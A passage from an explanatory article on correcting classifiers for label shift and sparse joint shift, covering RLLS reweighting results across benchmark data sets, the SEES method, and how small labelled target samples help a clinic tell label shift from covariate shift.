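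The next table shows results for the simplest correction, which trains a network on source data only, estimates the target frequencies with RLLS and reweights the network's outputs. The figures are accuracies averaged over all degrees of shift.

| Data set | Source to target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Adults (income) | Later years | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Different online articles | 86.8% | 89.1% |
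| MIMIC (hospital readmission) | Later years | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Camelyon (tumour images) | Different hospitals | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| VisDA (objects) | Synthetic to real images | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Office-Home (objects) | Product photographs to art, clip art and other photographs | 59.4% | 57.9% |
| DomainNet (objects) | Photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5% | 48.2% |

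Reweighting helped on both tabular data sets and the one text data set. Across all 11 image data sets, average performance rose only from 68.9% to 69.0%, and it fell only on the three where the kind of image changed most. One would expect this if the source confusion matrix no longer described the classifier's errors on the target, since RLLS would then estimate the wrong weights.

More complex methods also had trouble when class frequencies changed. Some train the network so that its internal features have similar distributions in the source and target data. If 50% of source patients and 80% of target patients are ill, matching these distributions forces the network to represent some ill target patients like healthy source patients. Under the most severe frequency shifts, most of the methods did worse than a network with no adaptation.

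Garg and colleagues largely fixed this in two steps. During training, they balanced the source classes and used the network's own predictions to approximately balance the target classes. After training, they estimated the target frequencies and reweighted the outputs. These steps often improved existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points when the frequencies had shifted a lot, and had little effect when they had not changed.

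The results support reweighting as a sensible default when the examples within each class look roughly the same as before. But these results measure accuracy, and a correction can improve accuracy while leaving the probabilities badly calibrated.

### When a few features also shift

Sometimes the change within classes is limited to a few features. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. Let s be the features that shift along with the class, and r the rest. The assumption is that

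q(r|s,y) = p(r|s,y).

If s is age, for example, sick people of a given age must have the same symptoms as before, but both the age distribution and the risk at each age can change. With no shifting features, this is ordinary label shift. With one or more, the class weight becomes w(s,y) = q(s,y)/p(s,y), and the correction keeps its familiar form:

q(y|x) = w(s,y)p(y|x) / Σₖ w(s,k)p(k|x).

If a clinic knows that age is the only shifting feature and has enough patients of each age, it can run EM separately within each age group. Finding the shifting features from unlabelled data is harder. The remaining features must distinguish the classes for every possible choice of shifting features, which is impossible if more than half of the features may shift. Chen and colleagues' SEES method looks for a small set of features and weights that together reproduce the target data.

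A test of SEES used COVID-19 data with a simulated change. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, 50% of younger and 80% of older people did, so the weight of a positive case was 1.25 for the young and 2 for the old. The change lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES identified age as the shifting feature and estimated a drop of 16.7 points. BBSE, which allows only one weight per class, estimated a drop of 26.3 points, and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6.

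On real shifts between US states or between years, the better version of SEES typically mispredicted the change in accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for BBSE. Under pure label shift, SEES did slightly worse than BBSE because it has more to estimate. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, and suggests improvements.

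### What a few target labels add

Even a small labelled sample from the target can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. When 26% of patients score 0.9 on the two-score test, label shift implies that 69% of those patients are sick, while covariate shift implies 90%. Among 50 labelled high scorers, about 35 would be sick on average under label shift and 45 under covariate shift. Choosing covariate shift if more than 40 are sick, and label shift otherwise, would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever of the two holds.

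The clinic should also label some low scorers. In the example with early-stage patients, 27% of low scorers are sick instead of the 2.7% expected under label shift, so labeling 50 of them would turn up about 14 sick people instead of one or two.

Labelling a random sample of target cases can also reveal a different labelling standard or a new class. If claudin-low tumours were as common in the target labels as in METABRIC, a random sample of 50 labelled tumours would have only a 0.7% chance of containing none. A new class that makes up 5% of cases would appear at least once in a random sample of 60 about 95% of the time, as long as the labellers can recognize it.

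Small samples are less useful for measuring how a rare class has changed. If 20% of patients are sick, 200 random labels include about 40 sick people, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 9 percentage points. At a prevalence of 1%, the same precision would require about 4,000 labels. Labelling more of the patients with high scores finds sick people faster, but the clinic must then weight the results to account for how it chose them.
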